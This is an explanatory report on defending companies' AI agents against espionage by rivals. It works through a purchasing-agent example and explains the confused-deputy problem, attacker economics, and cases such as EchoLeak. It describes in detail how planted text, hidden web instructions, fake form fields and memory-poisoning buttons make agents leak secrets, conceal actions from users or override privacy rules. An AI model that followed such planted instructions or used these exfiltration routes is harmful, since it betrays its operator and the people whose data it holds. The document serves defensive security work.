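# Protecting a company's AI agents from espionage by rivals

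## What an agent knows and how a rival can get at it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as reading files, sending email or making payments. The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model its tools. Companies use agents for work that buyers, clerks and analysts would otherwise do, and the agents need much the same documents. So the operator, meaning the company that runs the agent and whose interests it should serve, gives it prices, plans, designs and customer records. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Perplexity's experience running agents for millions of users, lists login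 credentials, financial information and business secrets among the data that agents often need. This data is spread over file systems, cloud storage, email accounts and chat platforms.

All of this interests a rival, which here means a competing company, or anyone acting for it, that wants the operator's secrets. In an invented example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent is to buy 10,000 parts for at most $95 each. The agent holds five confidential bids from suppliers and a secret design file. It reads suppliers' emails and negotiates with counterparty agents, which other companies send to deal with it. One supplier makes the part for $70 and also sells finished goods in competition with the manufacturer. If that supplier learned the $95 limit, it could hold out for a price near it, and each extra dollar per part would bring in $10,000. The design file would also help the supplier with its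 own products.

### One working cycle

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A purchasing agent can run on the same loop with different tools.

The loop starts from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which outsiders normally can't see. Here it states the task, the rules of conduct and the $95 ceiling, so the agent has the most useful number in the negotiation before it opens any email. No supplier should be able to write to the system prompt. But the model receives descriptions of the agent's tools alongside it, and outside firms may write some of them. Bolin mentions that the servers offering such tools can change their list of tools during a conversation.

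Software around the model then assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given to decide what to do next. The context includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the buyer's request, earlier messages, and any documents and emails the agent has opened. Each message is labeled with a role. OpenAI ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, and assistant, and the model should give more weight to the higher ones. Anyone whose words enter the context can influence what the model does next, so all five suppliers can influence the purchasing agent.

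Next the model reads the context and produces text, either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Every secret in the context must be sent to wherever the model runs, often another company's servers. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, and a purchasing agent built the same way would resend the ceiling each time. The outsiders who matter at this step are the firms that train and host the model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, places the developer at the top of the order of trust and notes that a dishonest developer could tamper with the model during training.

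To open the file of bids, the model makes a tool call. It writes out the tool's name and the details of the request, and ordinary software carries the request out. The model also sends email through tool calls, so secrets can leave the company this way. Exfiltration (moving confidential data to a place the attacker can read) can happen through a message to a supplier or a request for a web page whose address contains a price. A supplier can't make these calls itself, but it can influence them. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the details of a call come from a model that draws on everything in its context, so an outsider can steer the tool calls of an agent that reads a supplier's PDF.

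The software appends the tool's result to the context and queries the model again. After the agent opens the bids, the context holds five prices. After it opens the inbox, the context also holds whatever the suppliers, including the rival, chose to write. The secret prices and the suppliers' messages are now in the same text, and the model will use both to choose its next step. Chu calls this weakness "principal trust inversion". Tool results come from the agent's environment, which should be trusted least, but most agents treat them as highly trusted.

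The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it produces its final message. If the conversation gets too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may still contain a secret or a stranger's request after the original text is gone.

Some of what the agent learns goes into memory, the information it stores and reads back in later sessions. A note that one supplier came down to $88 last spring is as useful to that supplier's competitors as it is to the buyer. Memory holds secrets from many deals in one place, and outsiders can influence it whenever the agent takes notes on what they wrote. Chu describes attacks in which planted text enters memory in one session and takes effect in another, perhaps weeks later, so no single session contains evidence of both events. Copies of sensitive data also build up outside memory. Li and colleagues trace such data through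 tool outputs, working files, memory entries and the automatic messages that connected services exchange.

### Four routes to the secrets

A rival can use any of these openings, and the attacks fall into four routes:

- Turning the agent with planted text: the supplier's quotation contains a sentence, addressed to the agent, that tells it to attach the other bids to its reply.
- Questioning it: the supplier's agent asks whether $92 would be within budget, then $94, then $96, and notes where the tone of the answers changes.
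- Bribing or persuading it: the supplier's agent offers the purchasing agent something in return for the design file, or argues that fairness to all bidders requires openness.
- Breaking into the stores around it: someone steals an access token, a digital key that lets software act on an account without a password, and reads the agent's memory directly.

In the security literature, prompt injection is text that an outsider plants and the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text is in something the agent reads during its work, such as an email or a web page.

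A defender needs to distinguish the routes because they call for different remedies. A loyal agent may still give the ceiling away under questioning. An agent that takes a bribe may know exactly who is speaking and still act for the rival. Planted text passes off the rival's wishes as the operator's. Both planted text and bribery can produce a turned agent, one that acts for someone other than its operator, and such an agent can do harm beyond disclosing information. Li and colleagues describe an agent that buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less. A break-in need not involve the model, so improving the model's judgement will not stop it.

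### The confused deputy

Planted text exploits a fault that computer scientists knew about long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system allowed it to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

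A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. In Hardy's example, the deputy was a compiler. Nobody broke in, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. Hardy traced the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the company that installed it and the user who ran it, and could not keep the two apart.

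*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy formally, using a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent, which is allowed to open it, complies. In the purchasing case, (purchasing agent, bid file) is in R but (supplier, bid file) is not. The supplier doesn't even count as a user of the agent, since it has only sent an email.

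An ordinary permission check gives little protection here, because the agent is already authorized to open the file. Baig and colleagues tested a common arrangement in which a service holds many clients' data, lets the caller name a client, and checks that the caller has a right to that client's records. In 41 trials, they gave models a plausible pretext for requesting data outside their proper scope. The models made the request in 26 trials, and the service returned the data every time, with its check working as designed. One successful attack therefore exposes everything the agent has permission to read, including data its task doesn't require. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues warn that an outsider can manipulate one agent into instructing another that has more privileges.

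Hardy's solution was capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with a token from the company and its debugging output with a token from the user, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no token for it. This works because a programmer knows which line of code does which job and can attach the right authority to each. A language model has no separate lines of code for each job, and its request to open the bid file comes out of its whole context, which includes both the operator's sentences and the supplier's.

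In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to slip commands into database queries through web forms. Engineers largely ended the practice by passing the user's input separately, so the database could never treat it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only takes in a stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

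Developers train models to respect the role labels described above, but models can still confuse one role with another. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal states and found that they represent text written in the style of a role much like text that carries that role's label. A supplier's sentence that sounds like the operator can therefore acquire some of the operator's authority. *Silent Egress* (2026) draws another contrast with Hardy's case, in which the deputy is unsure which master it is serving. An agent that reads a web page may have the right master but be wrong about what that master wanted.

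Baig and colleagues hold that a language model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data. David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and the evidence fits this weaker claim better, since models do ignore many planted instructions. The difference matters little to a defender. Testing can't settle the matter because, as Baig and colleagues note, a run of passed trials puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate but doesn't show that failure is impossible.

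### The same worry around 2000

In the 1990s researchers expected software agents to travel networks on their owners' behalf, comparing prices and making bookings. *Agent Safety and Security*, a 1996 chapter by Goldschlag, Landwehr and Reed from the US Naval Research Laboratory, listed dangers that such agents and the world posed to each other. The world might corrupt an agent, so that it "continues to run but not as intended", or extract private data from it, such as a credit card number.

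*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a NIST guide, covers programs that suspend themselves on one computer, move to another and resume there. Jansen and Karygiannis wrote that a hostile agent could impersonate another agent, exhaust the host computer's resources or read data without permission. A hostile host could pose as a trusted one, refuse or delay service, eavesdrop on the agent, or alter its code and data. They took eavesdropping especially seriously because a host can watch every instruction the agent executes, and they warned that a visiting agent might expose "proprietary algorithms, trade secrets, negotiation strategies". Even if messages are encrypted, an observer who sees a procurement agent exchange a few with a vendor, report home and write to the vendor again can infer a sale.

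Their scenarios included manufacturers and suppliers negotiating through agents, and for such commerce they advised dividing the work between two agents. A "window shopping" agent with no power to pay or sign could visit vendors, while a second agent stayed at home with the signing key and completed the purchase.

Farkas and Huhns (2002) discussed industrial espionage directly in *Making Agents Secure on the Semantic Web*, a column in the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. They recalled that Venetian merchants of the 16th century used poison and bribery to gain market share, and predicted that software agents would allow "more subtle attacks". A competitor might take a company's customers by silently monitoring its marketing agents. An agent able to process large amounts of public data could also piece a secret together from harmless parts, so a spy would not always need inside access. They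 also observed that few agent applications of the time had any security measures.

One change since then is that the purchasing agent mostly runs on its own company's systems and reads text from strangers, whereas the mobile agent carried its secrets onto a stranger's computer. The old danger remains only on the servers of the company that hosts the model, which now have the role of the untrusted host.

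Turning an agent has also become easier. Jansen and Karygiannis feared that someone would rewrite a trusted agent's code, and their answer was for the author to sign the code so that any change would show. But a sentence planted in an email can turn the purchasing agent without changing its code, so its software would still pass that check. Older programs mostly followed steps that their developers had laid down, as Li and colleagues note, while today's agents work out the steps as they go, which makes it hard to list in advance what they might do with a secret. A rival can also question or persuade an agent that bargains in ordinary prose much more easily than a program that exchanges messages in a fixed format.

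NIST withdrew the 1999 guide in 2018, noting that current technology was far more complex than the environment the guide covered. In its 2026 request, NIST asked about weaknesses that come from the model, not those that agents share with other software. It listed hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still pursue the wrong objectives. The 1999 guide had no category for the last of these. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

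The principle of least privilege, which Goldschlag and colleagues called fundamental in 1996, is to give a program only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Under this principle, a purchasing agent would lose access to the design file while it is only haggling over price. It would keep access to the price ceiling, the bids and the suppliers' emails, because it needs all of them to haggle.

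## Deciding which secrets to protect and against whom

An operator can't guard everything its agent reads with equal care, so before choosing defenses, it has to decide which information matters most and who is likely to try to steal it.

### Taking an inventory

For each agent, the operator can list what the agent can read, who would gain from each item, how long the item stays valuable, and which outsiders can reach the agent.

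The list of what the agent can read should be based on its permissions, not on what it usually reads, and should include copies of the data. RAND, a US research organization, includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the attack routes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI developers can prevent theft of their trained models. The purchasing agent's copies are in its memory and in the logs of its tool calls.

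Who gains from a theft depends on who can use the stolen item. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from trained models to the research ideas behind them. It notes that a stolen training method is of little use to a thief who lacks the computers, data and engineers to apply it, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. Similarly, the manufacturer's design file is worth most to the one supplier that sells finished goods, but the other four could pass it on.

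They divide an idea's "shelf life" into how long it stays relevant and how long it takes someone else to discover it independently. The answers for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| What the agent can read | Who gains | How long it stays valuable | Outsiders who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 price ceiling | All five suppliers | Until signing, or longer if the next order has a similar budget | All five suppliers, by email or through their agents; the company that hosts the model |
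| Five bids | Each supplier, from the other four bids | Until the award, then as a guide to next year's prices | The same |
| Design file | The supplier that sells finished goods; other makers of similar products | Years, or until competitors can buy the product and take it apart | The same, for as long as the agent can open the file |
| Notes on earlier deals | Suppliers and their competitors | Several rounds of buying | The same, plus anyone who breaks into the agent's memory |
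| Access tokens | Anyone who wants the other items | Until they expire or the operator cancels them | Anyone who breaks into the systems that store them |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider small, simple ideas harder to secure than large ones, because one person can memorize them. The price ceiling is a two-digit number, so a single word or a change of tone can give it away, and a cap on how much data leaves the company won't protect it. They found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend.

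### When an attack pays

A rival that weighs its gains against its risks will attack when

pV > C + qF

where V is the value of the secret to the rival, p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and C is its cost. The expected penalty, qF, is the chance that someone catches the rival (q) times what the rival would then lose in damages, fines and business (F).

The bargaining range gives an estimate of V for the price ceiling. Any price between the supplier's $70 cost and the manufacturer's $95 ceiling leaves both better off. If they split the $25 difference evenly, the price is $82.50. A supplier that knows the ceiling can refuse anything much below $95. The leak can therefore cost the manufacturer up to $12.50 a part, or $125,000 on 10,000 parts, and the supplier gains the same amount.

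Competition may bring that figure down. If the best competing bid is $88, the supplier can't charge much more than that, and its gain over the even split shrinks to $5.50 a part, or $55,000. The bids are then a more useful secret to the supplier than the ceiling, because they show how much it can charge. An operator that hid only the ceiling would still have $55,000 at risk.

A rival's gain equals the operator's loss when each extra dollar passes from one to the other, but in other cases the two can be very different. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examined false news planted for AI trading agents to read. One item could push an agent into $16,000 to $17,000 of trades, while the attacker's profit from trading ahead of it was about $10 per agent. An operator should use the rival's possible gain to predict attacks and its own possible loss to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

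### How cheap attacks change the decision

If the supplier must pay a hacker $10,000 and runs no risk of punishment, the attack is profitable on average when its chance of success is above 8%. If the same attack costs $20, the break-even chance falls to 0.016%, or 1 in 6,250.

Cheap attacks also make small secrets worth stealing. On an order for 100 parts, knowing the ceiling is worth at most $1,250, so a $10,000 attack would lose money even if it were certain to work. A $20 attack is profitable on average if its chance of success is above 1.6%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes firms that spend little on security because they expect attackers to find them unprofitable, and argues that AI will make this much riskier.

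A rival can also keep trying. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attacks on a massive scale can be profitable even when few attempts succeed. If each attempt costs $20 and has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts cost $2,000 and have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attempts against a single agent aren't fully independent, since an agent that ignores a sentence once will often ignore it again, but the rival can change the wording or write to other companies.

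Some attacks cost very little. *Fake News, Real Crashes* estimates that generating a planted news item costs under one cent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) had AI agents solve a set of hacking exercises for under $20 in total, though nobody was defending the targets. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cautions that a reliable attack on a hardened product won't necessarily become as cheap as running a model, and notes that buyers pay millions of dollars for ways into modern phones and browsers. But a supplier that can email a company's purchasing agent may not need such an attack.

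When C is this small, the expected penalty, qF, is almost all that deters the rival. If the supplier has a 1% chance of losing $500,000, qF is $5,000. The $20 attack must then succeed just over 4% of the time to break even on the large order, and on the 100-part order it loses money even if it always succeeds. Good logs can therefore deter a rival without blocking anything. So can canaries, which are false records planted so that any use of them reveals a leak. Neither will deter an attacker whom the courts can't reach.

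### Grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five grades by the resources behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same grades in 2026. The last column applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Grade | RAND's name for it | Approximate upper limit for one operation | Possible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | A curious salesperson at a supplier |
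| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | A freelancer working for a supplier |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | An industrial espionage firm, or a disloyal employee with far less money but more access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency that collects industrial designs |
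| 5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A leading state that considers the product vital to its security |

The budgets help match attackers to secrets. Nobody would spend $1 million to learn a ceiling worth $125,000, but a design file that saves years of development might justify the expense. But RAND warns that a group that already has tools and infrastructure can attack one more target for far less than the full cost. States may also have motives that this calculation leaves out. The German research institute IAB (2025) distinguishes industrial espionage, which companies commit against competitors for commercial purposes, from economic espionage, which serves a foreign intelligence service and has motives beyond commercial ones.

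For each grade, the two studies list defenses that would probably stop it. The defenses for grades 1 and 2 are mostly standard good practice, such as multifactor authentication, regular software updates, and sharing secrets only with the teams that need them. Grade 3 requires formal classification of data, divided networks, and a program to detect disloyal insiders, which will noticeably inconvenience employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary corporate structure can probably still accommodate these measures. Stopping grades 4 and 5 could require shielded rooms, travel restrictions, and government help. RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

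An ordinary company can therefore expect to stop most grade 1 and 2 attacks, and can aim to stop grade 3 attacks on its most valuable secrets. Its agents should not have access to anything it must hide from a state.

These expectations rest largely on expert opinion about AI developers' models and research, and they don't fully apply to a purchasing agent. RAND left out prompt injection unless it makes a system run code, because other kinds are unlikely to help anyone steal a model. A company could therefore adopt every grade 3 measure on the list and still have an agent that reveals its bids when a supplier's email instructs it to.

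AI is also making low-budget attackers more capable. The AI developer Anthropic studied people who used AI for cyber operations and found that the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. It also found that carrying out every stage of an attack no longer requires the most advanced technical skill. The grades are based on attackers' people, time and money, so an operator needs to reassess what attackers at each grade can do as models improve.

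### What rivals have done

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant instructions in other people's AI assistants by hiding them in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks such a button, the hidden instruction is meant to add a note to the assistant's memory, for example to recommend the company first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies wanted to promote their products, not steal secrets, but a thief could try the same technique.

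Most of the recent lawsuits over theft concern employees. They typically involve trade secrets, which are valuable because they are secret and which their owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Rippling, which sells human-resources software, sued its competitor Deel in March 2025, alleging that Deel paid a Rippling employee, Keith O'Brien, to pass on confidential information. O'Brien testified in an Irish court that he had been a paid spy for Deel, according to *Deel scores a lawsuit win, but not against Rippling*. Deel denies Rippling's claims. It acknowledges paying about $6,000 but says the money was for living expenses, according to CTech's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations*.

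The case is still open. *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 25, 2026, the judge refused to block O'Brien's testimony or revisit a February ruling that let the racketeering and trade secret claims proceed. He also sent Deel's main counterclaims to arbitration.

In X.AI v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's AI company X.AI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to bring secrets with them, but it failed to connect the alleged theft to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time on June 15, 2026, and did not allow X.AI to amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that Lin held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling didn't settle whether anyone took secrets, and X.AI's separate suit against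 a former researcher alleges that he admitted taking some. If a company can benefit from a theft without leaving proof that it asked for it, its expected penalty is low.

Apple made a similar accusation when it sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees and a hardware startup that OpenAI had acquired, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Human Resources Director's *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (2026) reported at the end of November that OpenAI had countersued.

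Other suits accuse customers. Deel alleges that Rippling kept a spy in its customer platform for six months under a false identity (CTech, *Whatever means necessary*). Runlayer, an AI startup, says Rippling tried its product for a year and then built a near copy (Stan, 2026, *Runlayer sues Rippling over an alleged MCP-gateway clone*). A few suits, including those the medical AI company OpenEvidence has brought against competitors, concern attacks on AI systems themselves.

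These are all allegations. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade secret suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees, so a complaint alone is weak evidence of theft. None of the cases described here has established that a company manipulated a competitor's AI agent to steal the competitor's secrets, but experiments such as the trials by Baig and colleagues suggest that such theft is feasible.

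Surveys give different estimates of how common espionage is. RFBerlin's *Nine percent of businesses in Germany fell victim to espionage* gives a far lower figure than the German industry association Bitkom, which also counts data theft and sabotage. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, 67% of companies could confirm a successful attack, down from 87% a year earlier, according to eSecurity Planet's *Foreign Spies Linked to 37% of Cyberattacks on German Companies*. The share that suspected an attack but couldn't prove it rose from 10% to 29%. Of the affected companies in Bitkom (2025), 22% blamed competitors, 28% foreign intelligence services and 68% organized crime, with more than one answer allowed.

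The public record probably misses many cases. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Theft through an AI agent may be even harder to notice or prove. O'Brien could testify about what he did, but a turned agent may leave no evidence except the logs its operator kept. If the purchasing agent leaks its price ceiling, the supplier holds out for $94, and the manufacturer may think this is just hard bargaining.

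## Keeping planted text from turning the agent

A supplier that wants to know the $95 ceiling can start by writing to the purchasing agent. To steal secrets with planted text, an attacker needs five steps to succeed. The attacker places the text where the agent will find it, and the agent retrieves it into its context. The model then follows the text, gathers the secrets, and sends them somewhere the attacker can read. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft.

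### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step and identifies the safeguards that failed.

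The attacker planted the text by emailing it to an employee. The email carried no malware, so ordinary mail security would not block it. Microsoft also ran a classifier, a model trained to recognize prompt injection, but the attacker worded the email as a routine business request to the employee, and the classifier let it through.

The email then sat in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. To answer, Copilot searched the employee's mail and files and put the stranger's email in the same context as confidential documents. Reddy and Gujral treat this as a failure of least privilege and argue that outside email should never have mixed with internal documents.

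At the third stage, the only safeguard left was the model's ability to tell a stranger's request from its user's, but the model followed the instructions in the email. Those instructions included not mentioning the email, so the employee saw no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer.

Copilot could easily gather the secrets because it could read everything the employee could. The email contained a request for the most sensitive details in Copilot's context. As with Hardy's compiler, every permission check worked as designed.

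At the last stage, the attacker had to get past several safeguards. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attacker had it write the stolen data into the address of a web link in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links written in the usual format but missed those in a less common one. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker used an image instead, which the browser loads automatically. The browser could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request, and this service delivered the data to the attacker.

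Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on June 11, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

Most of these safeguards caught the obvious form of the attack but missed a variant. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, from February 2024, that also began with an email and put inbox data into a link, but the victim had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later EchoLeak worked without a click. A related attack, ShadowLeak, hid an instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out inbox data. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it.

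The last stage of the attack, getting the data out, is easier with the purchasing agent than with Copilot. The agent emails suppliers as part of its job, so an attacker doesn't need a trick with links or images.

### Attacks that use the agent's normal tools

An attacker can plant instructions for an agent without sending anything to the company. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes a study in which Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg tested an agent that could search both internal files and the web. The researchers hid instructions in a blog post as white text on a white background. They intended an agent that read the post during an ordinary search to look up a secret in the company's files and send it to the attacker's server, using the same web search tool it had used to find the post.

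Researchers made 1,068 attempts against each model, rewording, lengthening or encoding the planted instructions. Some models consistently followed the instructions, while others resisted nearly every attempt. Larger models weren't reliably safer, which suggests training matters more than size. A supplier could try the same attack by hiding text in its online catalogue and waiting for a company's purchasing agent to check a specification.

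In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a less conspicuous attack. The secret is already in the agent's context for a legitimate reason, and the agent is about to make a legitimate tool call. The planted text merely claims that the call must include the secret, for example because an auditor requires it. For the purchasing agent, a supplier could send a quotation form with a field for the approved budget per part and a note that the credit department can't process the form unless that field is filled in.

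In the experiment, models prepared a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation were in the context. The researchers combined six levels of pressure to include these details with four levels of privacy rule, and ran each combination once on each of five models. The models copied at least one protected detail into the tool call in 60 of the 120 sessions, including 40 of the 90 sessions with a stated privacy rule. The strictest rule prohibited all four details and took precedence over any memo, but models still leaked details in 8 of 30 sessions. All eight sessions used Claude models, and the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing under that rule.

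This was a small test, and the researchers captured the calls without sending them anywhere. Some sessions contained only blank fields and no memo, so the total may include leaks that no attacker caused. It may also miss some leaks, because the scoring software couldn't read 11 of the 120 replies and counted them as safe.

Even so, the results suggest that telling the agent in its system prompt to keep the ceiling confidential helps but isn't enough, because a plausible business reason can override the instruction. Reading the agent's explanations won't reliably reveal the leak either. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without using any of the language about hesitation or exceptions that the researchers searched for, so a monitor has to inspect the data in the tool call itself.

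### Companies that already plant text

The companies that Microsoft caught hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons were all real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft found their prompts within 60 days by examining links in email traffic. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The company's words therefore arrive as a message from the user, which gives them more authority than text on a web page.

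Unlike a thief, the company wants to promote itself, and its attack succeeds if the assistant reads the planted text and follows it. No secret has to leave the victim's systems, so checks on outgoing data won't detect the attack. The instruction also names the company it promotes, which makes it easy to trace, while a thief would try to stay anonymous.

Planted text can still be expensive. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent has stored a planted note to prefer one supplier and pays that supplier $92 a part when another offers $88, the manufacturer loses $40,000 on an order of 10,000 parts.

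Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. It found that the effect varied between assistants, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. A defender can search email and chat logs for links that point to AI assistants and contain phrases such as "remember" or "trusted source", and can check the agent's memory for entries that nobody at the company wrote.

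### How often the attacks work

The largest public test is a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with government institutes and AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in all but seven scenarios, hide it from the user. In one scenario, a planted email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked for the harmful action, and where concealment was required, an AI model scored how well the agent's reply hid it.

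The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that use business tools, as the purchasing agent does, compared with 2.5% against coding agents.

These rates don't directly measure the risk to a company. A supplier normally wouldn't see the agent's whole conversation or know exactly which tool call to cause, as participants did. But participants had to succeed in a single turn, while a supplier can write again after reading the agent's reply. Extended reasoning also seemed to help the one model tested with and without it, and most of the models ran without it.

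Small variations on one attack template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on other models, depending on the model. Attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who finds a way past the strongest model can therefore probably use it on most others.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, and newer models do better. The most recent round was in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers publish their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder gives figures for several Claude models in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and VentureBeat covers Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129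 browser scenarios.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that a low score doesn't prove a model is safe. They note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models give way to less than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition. They then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that try different wordings on the target model and share notes on what works. The group had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios to make the model call a harmless tool unrelated to its task.

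Gemini 4 Argon resisted best of the seven models tested, but it still failed in 34 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 90, and three models whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed in 99 each. A company that runs its purchasing agent on such a model to save money or keep its data in-house should assume that a determined rival can turn it.

| Model | Test | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds | Source |
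|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% in 1 attempt, 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen | 17.8% in 1 attempt, 78.6% in 200 (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 5.5% in 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% in 15 attempts | The Decoder |
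| Gemini 4 Argon | Group of attacking agents, no outside filters | 13% in 150 attempts, 34% in 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |

The tests are too different to use for ranking models from different developers. The two results for Opus 4.6 also show that a model's resistance to planted text depends heavily on the agent's job, so an operator needs figures for its exact model doing similar work.

### Repeated attempts

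If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, close to the average in Gray Swan's competition, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, the rate for the strongest model there, that chance is 22%. To keep it below 5%, an operator would need a success rate per attempt of about 0.1%.

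The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. In practice it can be wrong in either direction.

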